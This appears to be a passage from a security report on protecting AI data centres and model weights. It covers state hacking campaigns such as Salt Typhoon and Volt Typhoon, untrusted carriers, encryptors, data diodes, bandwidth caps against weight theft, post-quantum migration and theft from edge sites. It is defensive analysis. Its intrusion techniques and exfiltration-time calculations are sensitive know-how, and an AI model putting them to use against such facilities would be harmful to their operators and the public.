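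The hackers also made some use of SS7, the old signalling system that phone networks use to set up calls and texts with one another. A former official cited in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) said they used it for early reconnaissance. That official and another said the hackers did not break in through SS7.

The hackers took many call records, which show who spoke to whom, when and where, and listened to the calls of a smaller number of political and government targets. The people targeted included Donald Trump and JD Vance. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), the hackers also got into some of the portals through which police submit court orders for wiretaps, so China could have learned which of its agents the United States was watching.

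According to a homeland security memo reported by Defense One (2025), the group also compromised the network of an unnamed state's Army National Guard from March to December 2024. The group took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a map of the management network and the passwords to use it.

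Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the hackers are still inside carriers' networks. In December 2024 they said the hackers probably were, and Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that they did not yet know the full scope of the intrusions. Leatherman later called the group "largely contained" and dormant, according to FedScoop's *Salt Typhoon ‘largely contained’ in telecom networks*. But CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) reported that in February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing" and estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. Both officials may be right, because a group can be dormant in the networks it has already entered and active elsewhere.

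Outsiders have little means of checking whether carriers have fixed the weaknesses exposed by the Salt Typhoon hack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* says that AT&T and Verizon produced no documents to show that they had done so, and criticises the Federal Communications Commission for voting in November 2025 to withdraw the security rules it introduced after the hack. An operator choosing a carrier should probably assume that the intruders are still in the carrier's network or could return.

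### The report about a data-centre company

Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (June 2025) reported that CISA had listed Digital Realty as potentially compromised by Salt Typhoon. Digital Realty rents out space in more than 300 data centres and names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients.

The claim of an intrusion at Digital Realty came from one anonymous person. CISA would not comment, the company did not reply, and the government's various lists of victims didn't match. No official confirmation seems to have followed, but that is weak evidence against the claim, because carriers had their own reasons for silence. According to one source, outside lawyers had told incident-response staff at two large carriers not to look for signs of the group. The intrusion is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if confirmed,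 it would not show that anyone had reached a tenant's servers, since a landlord's own network is normally separate from its tenants' machines.

Such access could also expose traffic between tenants' storage and cloud services inside a shared data centre, according to an email that Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global, sent to Nextgov/FCW and that Route Fifty quotes. This traffic never crosses the public internet, so companies may protect it less. For example, an AI company might encrypt everything it sends to customers but copy checkpoints unencrypted over a private cable to a cloud provider's room in the same building. An intruder in the building's network equipment could then collect the weights without breaking into a server.

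### Treating the carrier as untrusted

A baseline should require operators to treat every carrier as untrusted, whether or not Digital Realty was a victim. The advisory says the hackers moved along links between carriers and their customers, and an AI data centre is a carrier's customer.

A security problem at one telecommunications company can spread to others connected to it. *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in 2024 T-Mobile's security staff traced suspicious activity to equipment connected to another telecommunications company. T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable. T-Mobile largely escaped a wider breach, but the search took months, and the company had specialists who knew which cable to cut.

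Some of the equipment along a route may belong to companies that regulators have already rejected. Between 2019 and 2022, US regulators denied or revoked the licences of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that all three remained deeply embedded in the American internet. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the orders did not require the companies to remove hardware or leave data centres, and that the committee counted 143 active network assets in US facilities. China Mobile's international network also appeared at least 192 times in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. The committee says this doesn't prove that the company took part, and it could simply mean that traffic to those servers had to cross some carrier's network.

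Traffic can also pass through a distant carrier that the operator has never dealt with. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and many accept these announcements without checking them. A false announcement can divert traffic through another country on the way to its destination. The committee counted 108,891 cases between January 2018 and May 2025 in which networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced American addresses without authorisation, though it accepts that some may have been configuration errors. Carriers can check announcements against signed records of who holds each address. This check detects networks that falsely claim to hold an address, but not every false claim about the route to it.

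An operator that distrusts its carriers encrypts traffic before it reaches any carrier's equipment, including the router the carrier installs on site, and keeps the keys itself. It checks every incoming message for forgery. It also buys service from two carriers whose cables follow separate paths, and makes sure the site can run safely for a while without either.

The alternative is to make the carriers trustworthy, which governments have been slow to attempt. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications networks, but CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. Congress might not have acted, but better-run carriers would help, especially against outages, which encryption can't prevent.

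### Encryptors and protected cables

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended receiver hold the keys, so a carrier that passes the message along sees scrambled data. However, many online services let a content delivery company decrypt traffic on its own machines near the customer, and anyone who breaks into those machines can read it.

For staff, the main step is to move calls and messages to end-to-end encrypted apps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Salt Typhoon hackers could potentially retrieve unencrypted calls and texts. Ordinary email can similarly be read on the server. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* relays reports that the group got into systems used by congressional committee staff, although it was unclear whether the hackers had read the messages. Encrypted apps don't protect a conversation from a microphone in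 the room, so Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the Red Zones in their SL5 draft. Login codes should come from a physical security key, never from a text message, since whoever controls the phone network can read texts.

The draft puts two encryption devices in series on each link between sites, so that the second encrypts the output of the first. Both must have passed testing at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Government contractors can obtain devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

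The devices also "fail closed", meaning that if one breaks, traffic stops rather than continuing unprotected. A link with two devices at each end has four that can fail. If each works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 17.5 hours for a link with one device at each end. Spare devices would reduce the downtime but also give an attacker more equipment to target. The draft lists this among its unsolved problems.

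Protected cabling makes the line harder to reach. Operators can, for example, run it through sealed or alarmed conduits and inspect it for taps. The US government normally requires such cabling for secret traffic only when the traffic is unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want it for all traffic from a Weight Enclave, the isolated section that holds the weights, that leaves a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is feasible between two buildings on a campus, but nobody can guard a thousand kilometres of fibre this way, so long routes depend almost entirely on the encryptors.

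### One-way links and RAND's inference design

A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other. Hacked software can't make it carry data backwards, because it has no hardware for sending data that way. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

A site that answers questions needs traffic in both directions. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres, which run models but do not train them, uses diodes and strict partitions. For example, a question could enter one partition through an inward diode, the model could answer it in another, and the answer could leave through an outward diode. An intruder who took over the machine that receives questions could not then use the inward diode to send data out.

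A diode that only lets data out doesn't stop theft by itself, since model weights can leave by the same route as answers, so the rules for what may cross have to be right. RAND wants designers to verify these rules with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component does only what its specification allows. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple parts, so the design leaves out every feature the site doesn't need, down to the level of circuits. Proving that a design is correct also doesn't show that the factory built the chip to match it.

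RAND's design aims to protect the confidentiality and integrity of models and data, but an operator would have to plan separately for a cut cable. RAND recommends starting detailed design work and prototypes now.

### Capping the way out

Thiergart and colleagues also want hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the weights are much larger than anything the enclave needs to send.

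The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the line's speed. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so a 10-gigabit-per-second line copies it in 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. The table compares that with two much slower lines and shows how much text each could carry if a token takes up about four bytes.

| Cap | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Most data in a day | Text output per second |
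|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds | 108 terabytes | About 312 million tokens |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days | 10.8 gigabytes | About 31,000 tokens |
| 100 kbit/s | About 2.5 years | 1.1 gigabytes | About 3,100 tokens |

At 1 Mbit/s, about 625 people could each receive 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. At 100 kbit/s, about 62 could. That would be enough for many research teams if the AI did most of its work inside the enclave and sent out only results. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave, combining results, or sending a short research plan to a less capable model outside, which would carry it out.

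A thief would also have to share the line with legitimate traffic. If the thief used only a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s line to avoid attention, stealing the model would take 2.5 years, the same as on the slower line, and the model would be well out of date by then.

A public chatbot is harder to fit under a cap. One million simultaneous replies at 50 tokens a second need 1.6 Gbit/s, and a thief who took over a line of that speed could copy the terabyte of weights in 83 minutes. The operator could divide the service among 1,000 separate enclaves, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap of 1.6 Mbit/s. Stealing the model from one enclave would take 58 days, but a thief who controlled all 1,000 could copy a different thousandth from each and have the whole model in 83 minutes. The cap therefore has to cover all the exits together, or the enclaves have to be separate enough that breaking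 into one doesn't give access to the others.

The method is also less effective for small models, since a 20-gigabyte model could be sent over a 1 Mbit/s line in less than two days. A thief could also compress a large model. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and the 93 days to 23, usually with some loss of quality. Over ten such lines, the compressed copy would take little more than two days.

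The bandwidth cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so it depends on searches at the door. It also doesn't prevent a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers, which leave the site legitimately. Thiergart and colleagues accept that operators need other controls wherever the weights aren't much larger than the output, and have not yet proposed specific speeds.

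### Training across several sites

The main objection to caps and isolation is that they could prevent companies from training one model at several sites. Companies want to do this because a single location may not have enough electricity or space. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models already described training across several data centres.

Two sites that exchange a terabyte of updates after every ten-second training step need an 800 Gbit/s link. Methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023) let each site train independently for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps reduces the requirement to 1.6 Gbit/s, which is still 1,600 times a 1 Mbit/s cap.

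Under the SL5 draft, operators may not connect Weight Enclaves at different facilities by network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that the sites could do reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and exchange updates by courier once a day. A courier carrying a terabyte a day would match a steady 93 Mbit/s connection, which is much faster than the capped line. But each site would work for a day without seeing the others' updates, and it is uncertain how well training would go. The disks would also need guarding.

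The disagreement is about how far to trust the encryptors. There is no need to cap a fast link between two enclaves if the encryptors work, because the link leads only to another place with the same protection. But if a state can defeat them, the link is well suited to stealing the model, because large transfers on it look normal. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far encryptors can be trusted, even when several are used in series, and ask for evidence either way.

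Until there is some, it seems reasonable to reserve the ban on such links for the highest level and let operators at lower levels connect sites through two encryptors. A company that expects to need SL5 should therefore look for a campus large enough to hold a whole training run. It would have to make that choice years ahead, when it buys land and power.

### The switch to post-quantum encryption

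All of these encrypted links could become vulnerable to large quantum computers. Two devices that have never communicated before usually begin with a key exchange, in which they send each other messages that anyone can read and both derive the same secret key. They then encrypt the data with a cipher that uses this key. The common key exchanges rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. The ciphers are much less vulnerable if the keys are long. Post-quantum encryption replaces the key exchange, and the digital signatures that rely on similar problems, with methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST published its first three standards for these methods in August 2024.

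An attacker who mirrors traffic at a carrier today can store it, break the recorded key exchange years later, recover the key and read the traffic that followed. Improving the link's encryption in the meantime doesn't protect traffic already recorded. An FBI official said in February 2026 that Salt Typhoon was probably keeping its stolen data "in perpetuity" for later use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly that the group is storing encrypted traffic from AI data centres, but it has had suitable access and storage is cheap.

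The harm from someone recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it later depends on how long the information stays valuable. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model recorded now and decrypted in four years would by then take a sixty-fourth of the original computing to reproduce. Its weights would have lost most of their commercial value, though they might still help someone to misuse the model. Network diagrams, customers' medical records and employees' vetting forms can stay sensitive for much longer. Operators should therefore move the administrators' and customers' links early, even though the training link carries the model's weights, which are the better-known secret.

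The danger became more immediate on 5 December 2026, when *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards. Both now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

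Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change.

An operator can't yet tell which of its links are affected. It also can't assume that recorded traffic is safe until somebody builds a large quantum computer, since two companies have used their models to find weaknesses without one, and another country might do the same with its own. Buying encryptors from two makers gives little protection if both devices use the same key exchange, because one mathematical discovery would defeat both.

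The operator could instead use a hybrid, which combines an old key exchange with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. This is a sensible precaution because the new methods have had less scrutiny. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. For a fixed link between two sites, the operator could also skip the key exchange and have trusted staff carry long random keys from one site to the other. This is practical for a handful of encryptors, though it wouldn't scale to millions of customers.

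Software for customers' connections can switch to post-quantum cryptography within months. Hardware encryptors take longer because the maker has to redesign the device and repeat FIPS testing, which has often taken more than a year. Accelerators and servers that check firmware signatures with keys built in at the factory may take the longest. If somebody learns to forge those signatures, the operator may be unable to replace the keys without replacing the chips, so purchase contracts signed now should require post-quantum signatures.

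## Edge devices: gateways to the facility and models outside it

Traffic from other sites, customers and staff enters an AI data centre through firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways. These are called network edge devices because they sit between an organisation's network and the internet. "Edge" has an unrelated meaning in "edge computing site", which is a small facility, sometimes a single machine in a cupboard, that runs models close to their users, for example in a factory or a hospital.

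Gateways to the data centre and machines that hold models outside it need different rules, because attackers want different things from them. A hacker abroad can use a firewall to get into the data centre, though the firewall itself holds no model weights. An edge computing site holds a complete copy of a model, which a thief can steal by carrying off the machine.

US rules on "edge devices" concern firewalls and routers, while ETSI's specification for AI platforms covers edge computing sites, so a buyer could easily confuse the two. If a standard required operators to patch every "edge device" and replace it once the maker stopped issuing updates, a new server in a factory cupboard would comply but could still be stolen. If the standard instead required locked cabinets and encrypted memory, a firewall could comply and still be hacked remotely through a flaw in its login page. An edge computing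 site needs both sets of rules because it has its own router.

### Laptops and home routers

A staff laptop can belong to either group, depending on what it holds. If a researcher downloads a small model to test while travelling, the laptop is in effect an edge computing site for that model, and the main worry is theft. If the laptop only displays the screen of a machine in the data centre, a thief gets little beyond saved logins, and the main worry is that somebody will use them to get into the facility's systems. RAND's second security level keeps weights on servers, which rules out downloading the model to a laptop.

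An employee's home router works like a gateway, but it belongs to the employee or an internet provider, so the data centre's operator usually can't patch or replace it. An intruder who controls the router can see when the employee's laptop connects, send it to a fake login page or attack it from inside the home network. The operator can treat the router like an untrusted carrier, encrypting everything before it leaves the laptop and requiring a physical security key that won't work on fake login pages. The operator may also want to supply routers to the few people who administer the management network.

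### Why states favour gateways

A gateway has to be reachable from the internet, so an attacker can try to break in from anywhere without first tricking an employee. It also handles many passwords. When someone logs in remotely, the gateway often checks their password against the company's central directory of accounts, and it may have its own account for doing so. Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation* reprints the US government's explanation of why attackers target these devices, which includes this link to identity systems and the devices' extensive reach into a network.

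Security teams normally monitor laptops and servers with software that reports suspicious programs, but many gateways can't run it because their makers ship them as closed systems with little storage. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, adds that spies can use a device's built-in traffic recorder to collect passwords as they pass through (Kutscher, 2026). Spies who do this may never need to touch a monitored laptop or server.

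Intruders can therefore stay for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on such devices, went undetected for an average of 393 days. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days would by then have lost the record of the first 303 days, including how the intruders got in.

Gateways also tend to stay in use after their makers stop updating them. An old router still passes traffic, so operators are in no hurry to buy a new one or to interrupt service to install it. Any flaw discovered after the updates end stays unpatched.

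### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has used these weaknesses to get into American infrastructure. Microsoft first described it publicly in May 2023. The main official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory CISA issued with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in allied countries. The NSA says the group targeted the office networks of communications, energy, transport, water and wastewater organisations.

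The hackers first studied the victim's network and staff at length. They then typically got in through a flaw in a gateway and looked for an administrator's password, which some gateways stored insecurely. With that password they reached the server that holds the company's accounts, copied its password database and cracked the passwords on their own machines. They could then log in as real employees and use the administration tools already on the computers, a practice called living off the land, so they installed little malware for antivirus software to find. The advisory, also published by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2024), says that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years.

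The group hid its location by relaying its traffic through hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. A utility checking its logs would have seen a connection from an ordinary American address. In December 2023 the FBI, under a court order, sent commands to the infected routers that deleted the malware and blocked the hackers from reconnecting. Restarting a router removed the block, leaving the router vulnerable again. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the hackers were rebuilding the network.

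The US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt or destroy operational technology (OT) in a major crisis or conflict. They thought its choice of targets didn't fit ordinary espionage, and said it could, for example, tamper with the cooling of server rooms. China has denied involvement, and no Volt Typhoon intrusion is publicly known to have caused an outage, so the purpose remains an inference, though a fairly strong one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the attacks at a meeting with American officials and linked them to US support for Taiwan.

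### Ten months in Littleton

The best-documented victim is a small public utility, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two towns in Massachusetts. CyberInsider's *Chinese state hackers maintained year-long access to U.S. electric utility network* dates the break-in to February 2023. The FBI alerted the utility that November. The hackers had access for more than 300 days.

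The attackers got in through a firewall with a year-old flaw, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade-press article. The Register reported in 2025 that Fortinet, the firewall's maker, had issued a fix in December 2022, but that the outside firm managing the device had not installed it.

Once inside, the hackers moved between machines using file sharing and remote desktop connections, which administrators use every day. Dragos (2025), which sells OT security monitoring, detected this movement close to the utility's OT. The hackers stole information about those systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Dragos says they got no sensitive customer data.

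It is less clear how close the intruders came to the controls. MITRE credits the separation between the utility's networks with keeping them out of the OT network. But that separation may have been incomplete, because Dragos reports that office and OT traffic had shared a network, which it lists among the utility's earlier problems, and the utility changed its network layout afterwards.

The utility had begun using Dragos's monitoring system in August 2023, but Dragos's analysts were not yet fully watching it when the FBI called. A small supplier of power or water to a data centre could easily be in the same position, with someone else managing its firewall and nobody checking its alarms.

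### Cisco firewalls in 2025

A later campaign used flaws that customers could not have patched. On 25 September 2025, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find all their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls. The agencies had to check the internet-facing ASA models for intruders by the end of the next day. Cisco attributed the attacks to the hackers behind ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign it had described in 2024, but did not name a country.

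The hackers combined two flaws that Cisco had not known about. One let them reach restricted parts of the firewall's remote-access pages without logging in, and the other let them run their own code with full control of the device. They switched off logging and crashed some devices to prevent investigators from examining them. On older models they also altered the code that starts the device, so their access survived restarts and software upgrades. Cisco saw this only on models without secure boot, a feature that makes a device refuse altered start-up code.

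The order also affected cloud companies that serve the government. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025) told them to notify each agency customer after completing the required action and to report any sign of intrusion. In November, CISA said some agencies had marked devices as patched after installing a version that was still vulnerable.

### How many breaches begin at a gateway

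Several current figures come close to measuring the share of breaches that begin at network edge devices, but none measures exactly that. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

| Verizon's measure | 2026 edition | Year before |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw in any kind of system | 31% | 20% |
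| Breaches that affected a network device | 5% | 1.5% |
| Flaws on CISA's exploited list that organisations fully fixed | 26% | 38% |
| Median time to a full fix | 43 days | 32 days |

The 31 per cent includes flaws in all kinds of systems, such as web servers, so it is too high for gateways alone. The 5 per cent covers breaches that affected a router, firewall or similar device at any stage. It also depends on how equipment is classified. Verizon's 2025 edition gave 0.3 per cent for that year, before Verizon started counting remote-access equipment as network devices instead of servers.

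According to DomainTools' summary of the 2025 edition, 20 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and edge devices were the target in 22 per cent of those cases, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. Together, these figures suggest that about 4.4 per cent of all breaches began with a flaw in an edge device. The share is probably much higher for espionage, because around 70 per cent of espionage breaches began with an exploited flaw. If edge devices were also the target in 22 per cent of those cases, they would account for about 15 per cent of espionage breaches. Spies also seem to prefer edge devices more than criminals do.

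Eclypsium (2026) reports that Pat Opet, the security chief of JPMorganChase, said half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were in devices at its network's perimeter.

Mandiant's figures are similar to Verizon's, with attackers using exploits to get in in 32 per cent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. Kutscher also reports that attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before the maker released a patch. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days suggests that a typical organisation is exposed for about seven weeks. This is a rough estimate, since it combines a mean and a median from different samples, and neither covers edge devices alone. For edge devices, SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports from the 2025 edition that organisations fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws, taking a median of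 32 days.

Verizon found that 60 to 70 per cent of listed flaws were still open after a week in every year it studied, however mature the organisation. It suggests that this may be close to a practical limit and that choosing which flaws to fix first matters more than demanding faster patching. An AI data centre might have 20 gateways and many thousands of servers, so fixing the gateways within a day or two should be feasible even if fixing everything that quickly isn't.

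### The US directive on unsupported devices

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on 5 February 2026. It covers firewalls, routers, switches, wireless access points, load balancers and virtual versions of such equipment, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026). *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet CISA released the same day with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines edge devices as technology on the boundary of an organisation's network that is accessible from the internet or other outside networks. A device becomes unsupported when its maker no longer monitors it for defects or issues security fixes.

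The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* (2026) sets out the deadlines, which all run from the date of issue.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Move unsupported software to a supported version if there is one, unless this would harm critical work |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which of their devices are on CISA's list of unsupported models |
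| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then; extend the inventory to all devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 5 February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

The directive binds federal civilian agencies and covers network equipment that contractors manage for them and services that contractors host on their behalf. It exempts operational technology and any service bought through FedRAMP's marketplace. The legal preamble, reprinted in *Binding Operational Directives BOD 26-02* (TripleHelix, 2026), also excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. CISA can't fine an agency, but it tracks compliance with the White House budget office.

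Private companies can't see CISA's list. Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the agency would not publish the list and had compiled it for equipment common in government. He advised other organisations to ask their suppliers when support for their devices ends.

Listing the devices may be harder than replacing them. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), from the US government's audit office, examined an earlier order for agencies to list other networked devices, such as building controls. Two years after the deadline for the first inventories, only 7 of 22 agencies had met all the requirements.

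In June 2026 CISA added a second directive, BOD 26-04, on which flaws to patch first. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts with contractors that run or support agency systems, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026) responded by bringing forward its rules for cloud providers on handling flaws, which it had planned to make mandatory in June 2027. The second directive may therefore affect an AI company that sells to the government through FedRAMP more than the first does.

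### The directive applied to an AI data centre

If BOD 26-02 applied to the AI company on the invented campus, the company would have to list its gateways, including those at the remote operations room, and remove unsupported ones by the same deadlines. Much of its equipment is probably new, so this might take little work. The directive would also cover a firm that manages the company's firewalls, through its contract with the company.

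The cooling contractor's office firewall would probably be exempt, because the contractor neither manages the AI company's network nor hosts a service for it. But an intruder who got through that firewall could reach the laptops engineers use to log in to the chillers. The landlord might also have an old wireless modem connecting the chillers to the internet, and the OT exemption could cover it. Companies use such modems to connect remote sensors, but attackers also use them as relays. In mid-2025, Verizon's researchers found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported wireless modems with management pages open to the internet.

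A version for AI data centres should therefore cover any gateway that protects a login to the facility, whoever owns it, and any OT equipment that connects to the internet. It could also have much shorter deadlines. Agencies have up to 18 months because they have to find and pay for replacements across large, old networks. If a data centre's 20 gateways cost $50,000 each, replacing them would cost $1 million, compared with $300 million for 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Small contractors would find it harder to meet short deadlines, and the operator might have to pay for their firewalls or remove their remote access.

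A strict replacement rule would not have prevented much of what happened in these campaigns. The Littleton firewall needed a fix that was already available. In the Cisco campaign, some of the affected models were still receiving updates, and no fix existed when the attacks began. Volt Typhoon's relays belonged to third parties, so no data-centre standard could have removed them. An operator can only avoid treating a nearby address as a reason to trust a login.

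A baseline would need further requirements for gateways. They should send their logs to another machine as they write them, in case an intruder switches logging off. The operator should keep the logs for well over 393 days. When attackers are already using a newly announced flaw, the operator should check the gateway for intruders as well as patching it, and be ready to disconnect it in the meantime. The management network should require a separate login that the gateway can neither read nor approve, so that controlling the gateway isn't enough to reach the servers.

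### A thief with the machine in hand

A thief can carry a large model out of an edge computing site in minutes, whereas a limit on outgoing traffic can stretch its theft from a data centre over months. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 35 gigabytes at four bits, so it fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum.

If a stolen machine's drive isn't encrypted, the thief immediately gets the model weights, along with any customer data and stored passwords. Some of those passwords may also let the thief connect to the main data centre until somebody cancels them.

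Encrypting the drive helps only if the thief doesn't get the key too. Many computers keep the key in a security chip that releases it at start-up, so that the machine can restart unattended. A thief who takes the whole machine can switch it on, and the drive will unlock. Researchers have also used cheap equipment to read the key from the wiring between the chip and the processor in some computers.

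The owner can instead keep the key at the data centre and send it only after attestation shows that the machine is one the owner has registered and that it started with approved software. If the owner cancels the registration as soon as a machine disappears, a thief who unplugged it can't get the key to its encrypted drive. However, a site can't restart after a power cut if its link to the data centre is down.

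While the model is running, its weights also have to be in memory. With encrypted memory, the processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips and keeps the key inside itself. This defeats an attack that Halderman and colleagues demonstrated in 2008, in which they chilled memory chips so that the contents survived without power long enough to be read. In some designs, encryption also stops the site's own administrators from reading the model. Accelerators have separate memory, which Nvidia does not encrypt on its H100. Nvidia relies instead on the difficulty of probing memory inside the same package as the chip.

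Both protections are weaker against someone who can work on a running machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack, which used equipment costing less than $1,000. They placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The Intel and AMD processors they tested always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and deduce secret keys, including one used to sign attestation reports.

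With such a key, a thief could make an ordinary computer pose as a protected one, and the owner would send it the key to the weights. If the owner accepts only individually registered machines, a key taken from a machine bought elsewhere is useless, but the thief could still attack a registered machine in its cupboard. Intel and AMD say their protection isn't meant to stop this kind of physical attack. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system and time alone with the server, which are difficult to get in a guarded hall but much easier to get at an unattended site, especially for an insider. Sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case would help, unless the thief knows how to get round them.

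The risk of theft grows with the number of sites, because each one holds the whole model. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft per year, a company with 200 sites would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one theft each year.

### Keeping the most capable models off small sites

The simplest protection is to run the most capable models only in well-guarded data centres and put smaller ones at edge computing sites. Users of the most capable models would then wait longer because signals would have to travel further. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which gives the minimum delays below. Real routes are longer, and equipment along the way adds some delay.

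| Distance to the model | Minimum round trip | Total for 100 requests in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 6,000 km | 60 milliseconds | 6 seconds |
| Through a geostationary satellite | About 480 milliseconds | 48 seconds |

Someone reading an answer will hardly notice the delay from a distant data centre. A 700-token reply at 50 tokens a second takes 14 seconds, and a data centre 6,000 kilometres away adds 0.06 seconds at the start. The delay matters more for software that sends many requests, each depending on the answer before it.

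Machines that must react within 10 milliseconds, such as some robots, can't rely on a distant data centre. A model that produces 50 tokens a second would be too slow for them even if it ran nearby, because it takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token. These machines need small, fast models anyway, and the restriction would not apply to those models.

The greater drawback of keeping the best models in a few places is that some users couldn't always use them. Ships, mines and military units may have poor connections or none, and some customers can't legally send their data abroad. A hospital whose connection fails would have to rely on its smaller local model, possibly during an emergency. Concentrating the models also makes each site a better target for sabotage, whereas 200 small sites would be hard to disable together.

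The restriction still seems worthwhile for most users, since it delays them by a fraction of a second and the company avoids putting hundreds of copies of the model in places it can't guard. A customer that needs the best model on its own premises could have it if the site met the same physical requirements as a data centre, including guards and control over who enters. RAND's design for highly secure inference sites is one possible template.

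The restriction on each model could also expire, since better training methods steadily lower the cost of building an equivalent until a rival would find that cheaper than stealing the original. A model that could help someone make a weapon should stay restricted for longer, because the harm it could do doesn't shrink as equivalents become cheaper to build.

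## Power, cooling and water systems

A company that keeps its most capable models in a few large data centres depends on the power and cooling at those sites. Accelerators stop soon after losing either one, because they run on electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The operational technology (OT) that runs the power and cooling includes the controllers on chillers, pumps, batteries and generators, and the building-management system, which is the software staff use to monitor and adjust this equipment.

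### How OT differs from office computing

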